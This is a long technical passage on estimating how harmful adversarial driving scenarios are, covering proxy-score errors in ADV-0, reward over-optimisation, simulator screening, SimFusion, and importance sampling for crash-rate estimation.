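The gain is how much more harmful the chosen candidates are than the average candidate. Suppose 32 candidates have scores with a standard deviation of 10 points and errors with a standard deviation of 5. Choosing only the lowest-scoring candidate gives an apparent gain of about 21 points, but errors could reduce it by up to 28, so the attack may be less harmful than one picked at random. Choosing the eight lowest gives an apparent gain of only about 12 points, but errors could reduce it by at most 9, which guarantees a small gain. These reductions assume the worst case, in which the errors fall where they do the most damage. Typical errors reduce the gain far less, and a developer who needs the single most harmful attack may accept the risk.

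### From scores to training pairs

A wrong selection wastes one drive, but the error lasts longer when ADV-0 retrains the generator, because the training labels come from the scores. In each pair, ADV-0 labels the candidate with the lower score as the better attack. It takes eight pairs per context and applies the two filters described earlier, which require the scores to differ by more than 5 points (the margin) and the paths to lie more than 2 metres apart (the distance filter). It then trains the generator with the preference loss given earlier.

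That loss uses only the label, so a pair with a gap of 6 points affects the generator as much as a pair with a gap of 50. A wrongly labeled pair with a small gap therefore counts as much as a correctly labeled pair with a large one.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* varied the two filters and measured how well the resulting egos drove:

| Filter setting | Crash rate | Ego's return | Pairs left per context |
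|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 25.5% | 44.9 | 7.6 |
| Margin of 5 points | 24.0% | 46.1 | 4.0 |
| Margin of 8 points | 24.4% | 45.6 | 2.5 |
| Distance of 1 metre | 24.6% | 45.7 | 5.0 |
| Distance of 2 metres | 24.0% | 46.1 | 4.3 |

The standard setting removes about half of the pairs and gives the best result, but the comparison includes no measure of spread. If each figure averages 30 training runs that vary as much as those in the main experiment, the standard error of a difference is about 0.34 points. In that case, the 1.2-point gain over no margin is probably real, but the half-point difference between margins of 5 and 8 could be chance.

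Requiring a minimum margin between two scores doesn't filter out every difference caused by error when the errors are as large as the margin. Suppose 32 candidate scenarios are equally harmful and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and 48% of pairs pass a 5-point margin even though there is nothing to learn from them.

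Close pairs can also be valuable when their labels are right. Bakshi and Bose trained a score on 300 pairs of robot clips that one person had compared. The person called 55 pairs ties and ordered 97.6% of the others correctly, yet a robot arm that searched hard for high scores never opened the drawer in 20 attempts. When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs by true return, the arm succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It never succeeded when they put only the decided pairs in true order, so the search had lacked the order of the close pairs.

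The two results are compatible because the labels that ADV-0's margin discards are often wrong, while those restored in the robot experiment were correct. A smaller margin may therefore work better when simulator runs supply the labels, but ADV-0's tests do not cover that combination.

### How a retrained generator drifts towards mistakes

Random errors partly cancel during retraining. If a random 20% of labels are wrong, the correct 80% outweigh them, so the average update is in the same direction as with perfect labels but about 60% as strong.

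Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out. Suppose the proxy always overrates one kind of manoeuvre, such as a car pulling out at a distance that leaves the ego time to brake. If this manoeuvre starts as 10% of the candidates and each round of retraining doubles its odds, it makes up 47% after three rounds and 78% after five. An ADV-0 training run has about 49 rounds. The estimated returns keep falling, so the training curves look healthy even though the attacks are becoming less harmful.

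The loop corrects some of these errors. After the ego brakes for the car and finishes its route, the new path enters the queue for that context. The same manoeuvre now misses one of the five stored paths, so the proxy rates it as less dangerous to the ego. The correction is slow because a training run visits each context only about 31 times, and it does not reach contexts where the stored paths are older. The loop also corrects only scores that overstate the danger. A candidate that the proxy wrongly rates as harmless rarely runs, so the loop gets no evidence against its score.

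### What work on over-optimised reward models found

Researchers who train language models call this drift *over-optimisation*. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models on labels from a larger fixed model that stood in for human judges. As they optimised harder against the trained models, quality as scored by the fixed model first rose and then stalled or fell. The underlying idea, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is older and is known as Goodhart's law.

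The usual explanation for these errors is a change in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how optimisation moves a model into regions where labels are scarce and the learned reward may extrapolate wrongly. A driving score trained on past drives has the same weakness.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best quality each could reach before further optimisation stopped helping. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 40% over that range. The pattern was the same whether they picked the best of many answers or shifted probability towards high-scoring ones, methods similar to ADV-0's selection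 and retraining. For a learned driving score, the result suggests that more data will allow only slightly harder search. A hand-written proxy does not learn from data, so extra drives do not remove the errors in its formula.

Bakshi and Bose's work is the closest parallel to scenario search, because their robots also pick from sampled paths by score. They started from a policy that already performed each task fairly well and let the robot search for better actions, at gentle and hard settings of the temperature. With a perfect score, hard search raised the return on four of the five tasks in their main comparison. With learned scores, harder search cut the true return by up to 76%, although the scores ordered between 75% and 97% of held-out pairs correctly. In one task, a score with 88% held-out accuracy had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the paths the robot was choosing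 among.

Two remedies from these experiments also apply to driving. The first is to set the temperature from measured accuracy. Bakshi and Bose compared the score's ranking with the true order on 100 pairs of the robot's own candidate paths, and searched less hard when the two agreed less. On two robot-arm tasks, this kept 86% to 94% of the starting policy's return and avoided every outright failure, but missed some gains where search would have helped. The second is to label paths that the search itself finds. When half of 500 labels came from the robot's own searches, the average return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Averaging several learned scores helped on some tasks and not on others, partly because scores trained on the same labels make the same mistakes.

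The parallel is limited because the robots' scores came from small networks trained on few labels, whereas ADV-0's formula calculates exactly whether two given paths make contact, and its stored paths change as the ego learns. ADV-0's results also show no collapse, and retraining on the proxy's labels improved the egos.

### False alarms

A false alarm is a candidate that collides with the ego's stored paths but not with the real ego, which brakes or steers away. Roughly half of the collisions that ADV-0's attacks cause with a replayed ego disappear when the ego can react.

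Checking for false alarms needs no extra simulation, because the search already runs every candidate it selects. The developer records the predicted return next to the measured one and counts how many of the predicted collisions actually happen. Selection alone produces a gap between predicted and measured returns, as the example with equal candidates shows. The developer can also run a few randomly chosen candidates to find out whether the score is too pessimistic everywhere or only for the candidates the search selects.

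Some false alarms are still useful attacks. If the ego vehicle brakes hard and then fails to move off again, it loses much of its return without any collision, so the comparison should use return as well as collisions.

### Misses

Sometimes a vehicle makes the ego stall or swerve off the road without ever touching it, as Candidate C, the car waiting at the junction, does. The proxy scores this candidate as harmless, so the search skips it, and the mistake doesn't appear in the logs because they cover only selected attacks.

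To find misses, the developer has to run candidates that the search would have rejected. A random sample from the half with the highest estimated returns is enough to start with. If 60 such runs produce no failure, the true failure rate in that group is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. If some runs fail, the developer can look at what the failures share. The score would need a term that measures blocked progress if the failures were stalls behind waiting cars, or overlap checks against the other traffic if they were crashes with third vehicles.

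### Stale scores

A score based on the ego vehicle's stored paths becomes stale if the vehicle's driving has improved since they were recorded. The search then keeps targeting weaknesses that the vehicle no longer has.

A comparison in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* gives an idea of how much these errors matter. One version built its preference pairs once, from the initial ego's returns, and used them to train the generator with the same training budget as ADV-0. The generator then stayed fixed while the ego trained for a million steps. Another method, AILP-Traj, used the current ego's returns and also rewarded the generator for imitating recorded traffic. All the egos learned with TD3, one of the paper's six reinforcement learning algorithms, and each figure is an average over five seeds.

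| Training method | Route completed | Crash rate | Ego's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 0.672 | 0.344 | 42.66 |
| ADV-0 without generator retraining | 0.690 | 0.314 | 44.35 |
| Fixed labels | 0.718 | 0.378 | 43.14 |
| AILP-Traj | 0.707 | 0.291 | 45.47 |
| ADV-0 with refreshed labels | 0.743 | 0.255 | 48.58 |

Egos trained with fixed labels crashed in 37.8% of drives, compared with 25.5% for those trained with refreshed labels. The fixed-label egos also crashed more often than egos trained without any adversary, although that smaller difference could be due to chance. A generator that targets a beginner's weaknesses is apparently of little use for training a better driver.

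The experiment does not isolate the effect of stale labels, because the generator with fixed labels also stopped changing. Separating the two effects would require a generator that keeps retraining on new candidates while the labels still come from the initial ego's paths.

To check directly whether the old paths are out of date, the developer can drive the current ego once in each of about 20 contexts, add each new path to the queue and score the same candidates again. If the top choice often changes, the old paths were out of date. Randomness in the ego's behavior can also change the top choice, so the developer should compare these changes with those caused by a second drive of the same ego.

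### Unavoidable crashes and the adversary's fault

The remaining symptom appears even when the score is perfectly accurate. If the adversary swerves into the ego at the last moment, or drives into an ego that has already stopped, the return is low and matches the oracle's value. The accuracy measures in the previous section cannot detect this problem because they evaluate only the estimate, and the fault is in the target being estimated.

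Selection magnifies this problem too. Mei and colleagues' expert driver failed on about 4% of the candidates from the unmodified DenseTNT. If these candidates were spread independently over contexts, 73% of lists of 32 would contain at least one. They probably cluster in difficult contexts, which lowers the figure, but even if they are rare overall, they can still make up a large share of the attacks that the search selects.

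ADV-0 does not sort its crashes by avoidability or fault, so its collision rates may include crashes that the ego vehicle could not have avoided or did not cause. A developer can sort the crashes afterwards, checking only the drives that ended in failure. If a strong reference driver survives the same attack, the crash was avoidable. A written rule can determine fault in the clearest cases, such as when the ego vehicle had been standing still in its lane for a second before impact, or when the adversary hit it from behind. Qiu and colleagues do similar sorting during the search, using a learned filter for ineffective accidents.

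### Is correct ordering enough?

The ADV-0 work acknowledges that its proxy is biased and argues that only the order of the candidates matters. Its condition is that for any two candidates,

$$J(Y_a) < J(Y_b) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[\hat{J}(Y_a)] < \mathbb{E}[\hat{J}(Y_b)]$$

Of two candidate scenarios, the one that is truly worse for the ego vehicle must have the lower score on average. If it does, retraining moves the generator in the right direction even when every score is wrong by many points.

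This is sound for the labels, which depend only on which score is lower, but not for the whole system, because the softmax and the 5-point margin depend on the size of the differences between scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the order unchanged but has the same effect on selection as dividing the softmax temperature by ten.

The condition must also hold for every pair, and the simulator check contradicts this. Even among pairs whose oracle returns differ by more than five points, the proxy gets about 20% wrong. Some of these errors may be noise, because each oracle return comes from a single drive and the condition concerns averages. Others are systematic, such as the reversal of candidates A and C in the earlier example, and would remain after averaging over more drives.

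The case for the proxy therefore rests on experiment. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* retrained the generator with labels from five scores of different quality and measured the trained egos:

| Score used for the labels | Rank correlation | Ego's return | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision only | 0.58 | 42.8 | 0.270 |
| Progress and collision | 0.69 | 45.0 | 0.254 |
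| Full proxy with 10% noise | 0.73 | 45.6 | 0.243 |
| Full proxy | 0.77 | 46.1 | 0.240 |
| Simulator returns | 1.00 | 46.3 | 0.237 |

Replacing the proxy with simulator returns raised the ego's return by 0.2 points, less than the likely standard error of 0.34. The proxy's remaining errors seem to matter very little for training the ego.

Retraining ADV-0's generator on a poor score, with labels based only on collisions, brought no measurable benefit. The return was 42.8, against 42.7 without retraining, and the crash rate was slightly higher (0.270 against 0.258). Adding progress to the labels produced about two thirds of the full gain.

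The table cannot be used to set a safe minimum for the rank correlation, because the five scores differ in the kind of error they make as well as its size. Added noise is random, so its errors partly cancel, but a score that leaves out progress misranks the same kinds of candidate every time. Two scores with a correlation of 0.7 could therefore train quite different egos.

The result also concerns training and is weaker evidence about testing. An ego vehicle in training meets thousands of attacks, so a few poorly chosen ones hardly matter. But a test before release may use one attack per context, and a poor choice can make the test miss the failure it was meant to find.

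### What staying close to normal traffic prevents

ADV-0 limits the drift by keeping the generator close to DenseTNT's original traffic model. This rules out the crudest exploits, such as vehicles that jump sideways or appear from nowhere, and keeps the candidates near the kinds of path the developer has checked.

Keeping the search close to the traffic model cannot correct a score that is wrong about normal driving. Most false alarms involve ordinary manoeuvres, such as a car pulling out and the ego vehicle braking without incident. These manoeuvres are highly likely under the traffic model, so a search that stays close to it can still choose them. On two of Bakshi and Bose's robot tasks, the true return fell as soon as the search moved away from its starting point, so no limit on the distance would have produced a gain.

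The usual measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows the more they differ. Picking the attack with the lowest of 32 scores already gives a divergence of $\log 32 - 31/32 \approx 2.5$ from the generator's distribution, and a limit on the generator does not restrict this selection. An average can also hide large changes. A mean divergence of 0.27 could come from a small shift everywhere, or from a shift of 2.5 in 11% of contexts and none in the rest.

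After two million training steps, ADV-0 had a "KL drift" of 0.27, compared with 0.18 for ADV-0 without generator retraining and 0.11 for CAT. The ADV-0 paper doesn't define this measure, but it can't reflect only changes in the generator, because the other two systems never retrain their generators. None of the runs diverged.

Closeness to normal traffic is also the basis of a theoretical guarantee for the trained ego:

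$$J_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\, V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

Here $J_{\text{real}}$ is the ego's expected return in real traffic, $J_{\text{adv}}$ is its return against the generator, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest return possible. With ADV-0's discount of 0.99, the factor in front of the root is 140 times $V_{\max}$. If the divergence is 0.27, the bound subtracts 73 times the largest possible return, so it holds for any driver. The divergence would have to fall below about 0.0002 for the bound to exclude anything. The proof also assumes that DenseTNT's traffic closely matches real traffic, including its rare events. The formula supports the general idea of limiting the drift, but the evidence that ADV-0's egos drive better comes from the tests.

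## Dividing the simulation budget between cheap scores and full runs

Testers can use a low-compute score to shortlist a few candidate attacks, then run those in the simulator to make the final choice. Errors in the score then matter only if they keep the most harmful candidate off the shortlist.

### Screening

The simplest way to divide the budget is to score all 32 candidates in a context, simulate the four with the lowest scores and keep the one with the lowest measured return. This takes one eighth of the rollouts needed to simulate all 32. In ADV-0's simulator check, the proxy's four lowest-scoring candidates included the most harmful one 84% of the time, while its single lowest-scoring candidate was the most harmful 61% of the time. The 84% is calculated from the data in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, not measured in a working system,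 because ADV-0 doesn't simulate a shortlist.

The shortlist always includes the proxy's first choice, so its average regret on the same data can't exceed that choice's average of 2.3 points. If the shortlist's misses average 5.9 points of regret, like the proxy's mistakes, its overall average falls to about 0.9. It could be higher, because the proxy's worst errors probably occur in the contexts where the shortlist fails.

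Screening saves the most time in slow simulators. For the long CARLA scenarios mentioned earlier, a shortlist of four cuts the time for 20 contexts from nearly six days to 17 hours. In MetaDrive, a full pass over 400 contexts takes 12 to 16 minutes, so a developer who needs only one pass can skip screening. Screening would also help little in ADV-0's training, where even perfect labels barely improved the ego.

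If only two of the 32 candidates touch a stored path, the other 30 all score the same, so the developer should fill the remaining two places at random from them. The developer can find an attack like candidate C, the waiting car, only through these random picks.

### Surrogate-assisted testing

Screening simulates a fixed number of candidates per context. In surrogate-assisted testing, which comes from software engineering, the developer decides separately for each test whether to run the simulator. The developer fits a model to past runs, uses its prediction when that is clearly a pass or a fail, and runs the simulator otherwise.

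Suppose a test fails when the ego vehicle comes within 1 metre of a pedestrian, and the model's predictions of that distance are off by 0.4 metres on average. A predicted distance of 2 metres gives a range of 1.6 to 2.4, a clear pass. A prediction of 0.5 gives 0.1 to 0.9, a clear fail. A prediction of 1.2 gives 0.8 to 1.6, which includes the 1-metre limit, so the test goes to the simulator.

The width of the range determines how many failures the method misses. If the errors are normally distributed, a range of one average error on either side of the prediction contains the true value only 57% of the time. A test with a predicted gap of just over 1.4 metres would count as a clear pass despite having a 21% chance of being a failure. A wider range prevents some of these mistakes but requires more simulator runs.

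*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) sorts 14 methods by how they use a surrogate model. Eight use it to predict a test's score, three to direct the search towards promising regions, and three to select individual tests. Some methods use the model only to discard unpromising tests and simulate all the others, so every failure they report comes from a simulator run. Others train several models and run the simulator when the models' predictions disagree.

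### What the replications confirmed

Nejati and colleagues also tried to replicate two of their own earlier results. One concerned NSGAII-DT, a genetic search for testing driver-assistance systems. It trains decision trees on the tests already run to find the ranges of speeds and positions that tend to produce failures, then searches within those ranges. The trees guide the search but don't replace any simulator runs.

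The original study tested an emergency braking system with a pedestrian crossing the road. The replication tested a different industrial system, automated valet parking, with a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car. Each study compared NSGAII-DT with the same genetic search without decision trees and allowed time for at least 1,000 simulations.

| Result | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
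| Distinct failures, without trees | 411 | 639 |
| Distinct failures, with trees | 731 | 1,733 |
| Ratio | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Spread of the best solutions | Clearly better with trees | Almost the same |
| Hypervolume | Better with trees throughout | Early lead disappeared |

Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores the best solutions cover. Nejati and colleagues suspect that the measure of spread is part of the problem, since it can be misleading when the number of solutions changes during the search, as happens in NSGAII-DT.

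The advantage in distinct failures persisted, but two failures count as distinct even if they differ only slightly in one input value, such as a pedestrian's walking speed. A search that concentrates on small regions will collect many such near-duplicates, so the ratio of 2.7 may overstate how many different weaknesses it found.

The other replication covered ARIsTEO, which uses surrogates to test models of control systems, including an automatic transmission and a wind turbine. Nejati and colleagues compared its results across three years of a public competition. Most were stable, and several of the large changes came from set-up errors. In 2020, for example, one requirement had its subtraction the wrong way round, and ARIsTEO reported a violation in all 50 trials, using a single simulation in each. With the requirement corrected and a longer simulation time, it found none in 50 trials.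 A failure that is surprisingly easy to find is therefore a reason to check first whether failure was defined correctly.

### Choosing between a fast and a detailed simulator

The classifier in *SimFusion* predicts whether a fast simulator and a detailed one would give the same verdict, which is easier than predicting how the ego will drive, as a surrogate must. MultiSim runs every new test in two simulators, whereas SimFusion normally picks one of them during the search.

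The fast simulator can report a failure that the detailed one doesn't, which misdirects the search. Worse, it can pass a scenario that fails in the detailed simulator, so the search misses a real failure. SimFusion therefore uses the fast simulator only when the classifier gives a probability above 0.8 that the two will agree.

The developer first runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trains the classifier on the scenarios' parameters, such as the speeds of the ego vehicle and the pedestrian. A genetic search then generates new scenarios and sends each to one of the two simulators. Failures from the fast simulator count only if the detailed one confirms them.

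The tests covered Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and FrenetiX, which plans the vehicle's path. Both also run on real research vehicles.

| | Emergency braking | Cut-in | Highway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Autoware Mini | Autoware Mini | FrenetiX |
| Fast simulator | Autoware Mini's own | Autoware Mini's own | CommonRoad |
| Detailed simulator | CARLA | CARLA | BeamNG |
| Failure | Under 1 m from the pedestrian while moving | Time-to-collision under 0.5 s | Under 0.5 m from a vehicle, or over 2 m from the goal |
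| Time per search | 3 hours | 2.5 hours | 6 hours |

Each method ran six times in each scenario. The next table gives the average number of confirmed failures per search. Like those described above, the surrogate method uses a model that predicts each score and a range around it.

| Method | Emergency braking | Cut-in | Highway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
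| Surrogate-assisted | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

Across the three scenarios, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures as detailed-only testing and 1.6 times as many as surrogate-assisted testing. It used 3,085 detailed runs during the searches, 31% fewer than the 4,500 that detailed-only testing used. Surrogate-assisted testing did worse than detailed-only testing on cut-ins, although it evaluated more than twice as many scenarios.

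SimFusion also found more varied failures. When the researchers grouped all failures by how the drives unfolded, SimFusion's covered 88% to 100% of the groups, depending on the scenario, compared with 60% to 83% for detailed-only testing. The surrogate found many emergency-braking failures, but they covered only 11% of the groups because so many were near-duplicates.

### Where SimFusion's advantage comes from

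The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of the sampled scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of the scenarios they agreed on were passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both. *SimFusion* states that the fast simulators missed real failures more often than they reported false ones, but the precision and recall figures in its footnote imply the reverse. Either way, the fast simulators reproduced at most about a quarter of the detailed simulators' failures.

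The classifier may do no better than a rule that always predicts agreement. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 to 0.87 for Autoware Mini and 0.75 for FrenetiX. If these scores are for predicting agreement, the rule would score about 0.88 and 0.77 at the overall agreement rates.

A better test replaced the classifier with a random choice between the two simulators. SimFusion found 17% more failures than this version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. *SimFusion* attributes the gains to the classifier, not to having two simulators. But if these percentages apply to the averages in the table, random choice would have found about 1.8 times as many failures as detailed-only testing for Autoware Mini and 2.2 times as many for FrenetiX. About 70% of the gain would then come from using both simulators, even without the classifier.

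Speed can't explain most of the gain either. The fast simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones, and SimFusion sent 62% of its scenarios to the detailed ones. On cut-ins, SimFusion ran slightly fewer scenarios than detailed-only testing (305 against 320) but found 38% more failures. A plausible but untested explanation, suggested in *SimFusion*, is that the two simulators give high scores to different scenarios, so a search that uses both explores more widely.

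SimFusion also misses failures. The researchers reran a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, this time using the detailed one. In the emergency-braking scenario 20% failed, and for FrenetiX 16% did. If the samples are representative, SimFusion missed up to 34 failures per search in emergency braking, where it found 247, and up to 10 for FrenetiX, where it found 44.

### Counting the cost of training

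SimFusion's headline results leave out the time needed to train the classifier. Collecting the paired runs for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as one emergency-braking search. In a separate calculation, *SimFusion* spreads the training time over six searches, which raises the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for surrogate-assisted testing with its own training included.

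Whether SimFusion saves time depends on the number of searches. For a single emergency-braking search, including training time brings it to about 152 seconds per failure, slightly more than the 142 seconds for testing with the detailed simulator alone. SimFusion is faster from the second search on. Its advantage is smaller on cut-ins, where it would need eight searches to break even if producing the training data took another 7.4 hours.

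None of these times include confirming the failures in the detailed simulator. A developer comparing methods should add up the time for the paired runs, the search and the confirmation runs.

### Moving failures from a simple simulator to a detailed one

A failure in a simple simulator can also serve as the starting point for a search in a detailed one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, developed this idea for a method that uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely way for a system to fail. In their tests the adversary controls a pedestrian and the noise in the ego's sensors. Its reward at each step is

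$$R(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the ego has failed} \\ \log P(a_t \mid s_t) & \text{if it has not failed and time remains} \\ -\infty & \text{if time runs out without a failure} \end{cases}$$

where $P(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the adversary's action in ordinary conditions. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest total belongs to the most likely sequence of actions that ends in a failure.

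Replaying a failure from the simple simulator in the detailed one often doesn't work, because the ego may brake slightly earlier and stop in time. Koren and colleagues instead use the failure as a guide, with a technique called the *backward algorithm*:

1. Start the detailed simulator ten steps before the end of the original failure and train the adversary from there.
2. Once it causes a failure, move the starting point four steps back and train again.
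3. Continue until the adversary can cause a failure from the beginning of the scenario.

If five starting points in a row produce no failure, the method rejects the original failure as an error of the simple simulator. Training begins near the end of the drive, so the first runs are short and the method can reject many of these errors quickly.

Koren and colleagues tested this on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with four kinds of difference between the simulators. The table gives the number of simulation steps needed to find a failure.

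| What the simple simulator simplifies | Simple steps first | Detailed steps with the guide | Detailed steps without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filtering of noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| No simulated laser scanner | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The guide reduced the detailed steps in every case, but the simple steps take time too. In the filtering case, 112,000 simple steps saved 26,200 detailed ones, which saves time overall only if the simple simulator is more than four times as fast per step. The speed difference would have been too small in every one of SimFusion's pairs. The table gives one result per case and no measure of how much results would vary across repeated searches.

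Reusing the adversary's network from the simple simulator, instead of training a new one, further cut the number of steps in the detailed simulator, to 2,750 in the filtering case. But in some other trials the reused network found no failure, while a new network did. Koren and colleagues recommend trying the reused network first and training a new one from scratch if that finds no failure.

They also ran the method in DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed industrial simulator, where it found a failure after 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. At that speed, the 44,800 steps that an unguided search needed in two of the other cases would take about 110 hours. The ego vehicle still used a simple hand-written controller, so the run shows that the method can work in DriveSim but doesn't show how it performs with a full driving system.

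A search guided this way is more likely to find failures that also exist in the simple simulator. Koren and colleagues accept this bias when the aim is to find an instructive failure, but warn that it could make estimates of the total probability of failure much too low.

### Correcting a wrong surrogate when estimating a crash rate

The crash rate is the chance of a crash averaged over scenarios as they occur in traffic:

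$$\mu = \sum_x P(A \mid x)\, p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often scenario $x$ occurs, and $P(A \mid x)$ is the chance that the ego vehicle crashes in it. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) sets out the plain estimate of the crash rate, which is the share of scenarios drawn from natural traffic that end in a crash. If the true rate is 2 in 10,000, it takes about 500,000 tests to get the standard error down to 10% of that rate.

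*Importance sampling* draws dangerous scenarios more often and corrects for it afterwards. If $q(x)$ is the probability of testing scenario $x$, the estimate from $n$ tests is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A \mid x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

In practice, each test's result, 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, replaces $P(A \mid x_i)$. A scenario that is 1,000 times as common in the tests as in traffic gets a weight of 1/1,000.

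Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019) use a surrogate driver to choose $q$ in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*. They multiply the surrogate's chance of crashing in each scenario by how often the scenario occurs, and put the scenarios with the highest products into a library. They draw most tests from the library, in proportion to these products, and a small share from all other scenarios with equal probability.

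The surrogate can be wrong without biasing the estimate, because it only decides which scenarios to test. The results come from the real ego, and the weights correct for the uneven selection. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states that this requires every scenario in which the ego could crash to have some chance of being tested.

The price of a wrong surrogate is variance. For a single test it is

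$$\sigma^2 = \sum_x \frac{\left(P(A \mid x)\,p(x)\right)^2}{q(x)} - \mu^2$$

and the number of tests needed for a given precision grows in proportion to it. The sum becomes very large if $q(x)$ is tiny for a scenario in which the ego does crash.

Suppose an ego vehicle always crashes in exactly two scenarios, each of which makes up 0.01% of natural traffic. The table gives the number of tests needed for a standard error of 10%.

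| How the developer chooses tests | Chance of testing the first crash scenario | Chance of testing the second | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From natural traffic | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 500,000 |
| With a perfect surrogate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| With a surrogate that wastes half the tests on harmless scenarios | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100 |
| With a surrogate that overlooks the second scenario | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 250,000 |
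| The same, with ten times as many scenarios outside the library | 0.9 | 0.00001 | 2,500,000 |

Overrating harmless scenarios does little harm, but overlooking one dangerous scenario removes most of the benefit or makes the method worse than plain sampling. A small test can also hide this problem. With 1,000 tests and the surrogate in the fourth row, there is a 90% chance that the second crash scenario never comes up, and the estimate is then about half the true rate but looks very precise. If the scenario comes up once, that single crash raises the estimate to more than five times the true rate. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) likewise warns that importance sampling may be inaccurate when the number of tests is strictly limited.

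Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, reduce the variance by correcting the surrogate during testing. They first run the real ego on scenarios from inside and outside the library, and suggest taking about half from outside. A statistical model then estimates how far the surrogate's crash probability is from the ego's in the untested scenarios. They update the library, choose the next test where it should improve the estimate most, and repeat. In a cut-in study, this reduced the number of tests by a further factor of 10 to 100 compared with a fixed library. That study varied only the distance and relative speed at the cut-in, which gave 3,420 scenarios. Covering whole adversary paths would be much harder.

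The shortlist from the start of this section can't produce a crash rate, because the 28 rejected candidates have no chance of being tested. Adding one of them at random repairs this. If the 32 candidates are a fair sample of traffic, an unbiased estimate of the share that end in a crash is

$$\frac{c + 28\,r}{32}$$

where $c$ is the number of crashes among the four shortlisted candidates and $r$ is 1 if the random candidate also led to a crash and 0 otherwise. One crash in the random run adds 0.875 to the estimate for that context, so the figure is useful only as an average over many contexts. It also requires the original traffic model, because a generator retrained to cause failures no longer produces a fair sample.

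### Which estimator to use

| Situation | Estimator that fits | Check to run | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training an ego that keeps changing | Rule-based proxy on recent ego paths, or full simulation if the simulator is fast enough | Compare predicted and measured returns for the attacks that run anyway, and simulate all candidates in some contexts at several checkpoints | Predicted returns keep falling but measured returns do not |
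| Testing a finished ego | Rule-based proxy to choose a shortlist, then rollouts | Simulate a random sample of rejected candidates | Rejected candidates turn out worse for the ego than the shortlisted ones |
| Estimating a crash rate | Surrogate to choose the tests, simulator runs for the results, and weights to correct the selection | Confirm that every scenario can be drawn, and calculate how much each crash adds to the estimate | One or two crashes account for most of the estimate |
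| Testing an ego that drives from camera or laser data | Fast simulator where it reliably agrees with the detailed one, and the detailed one elsewhere | Rerun a sample of the fast simulator's passes in the detailed simulator | Many of those passes become failures |
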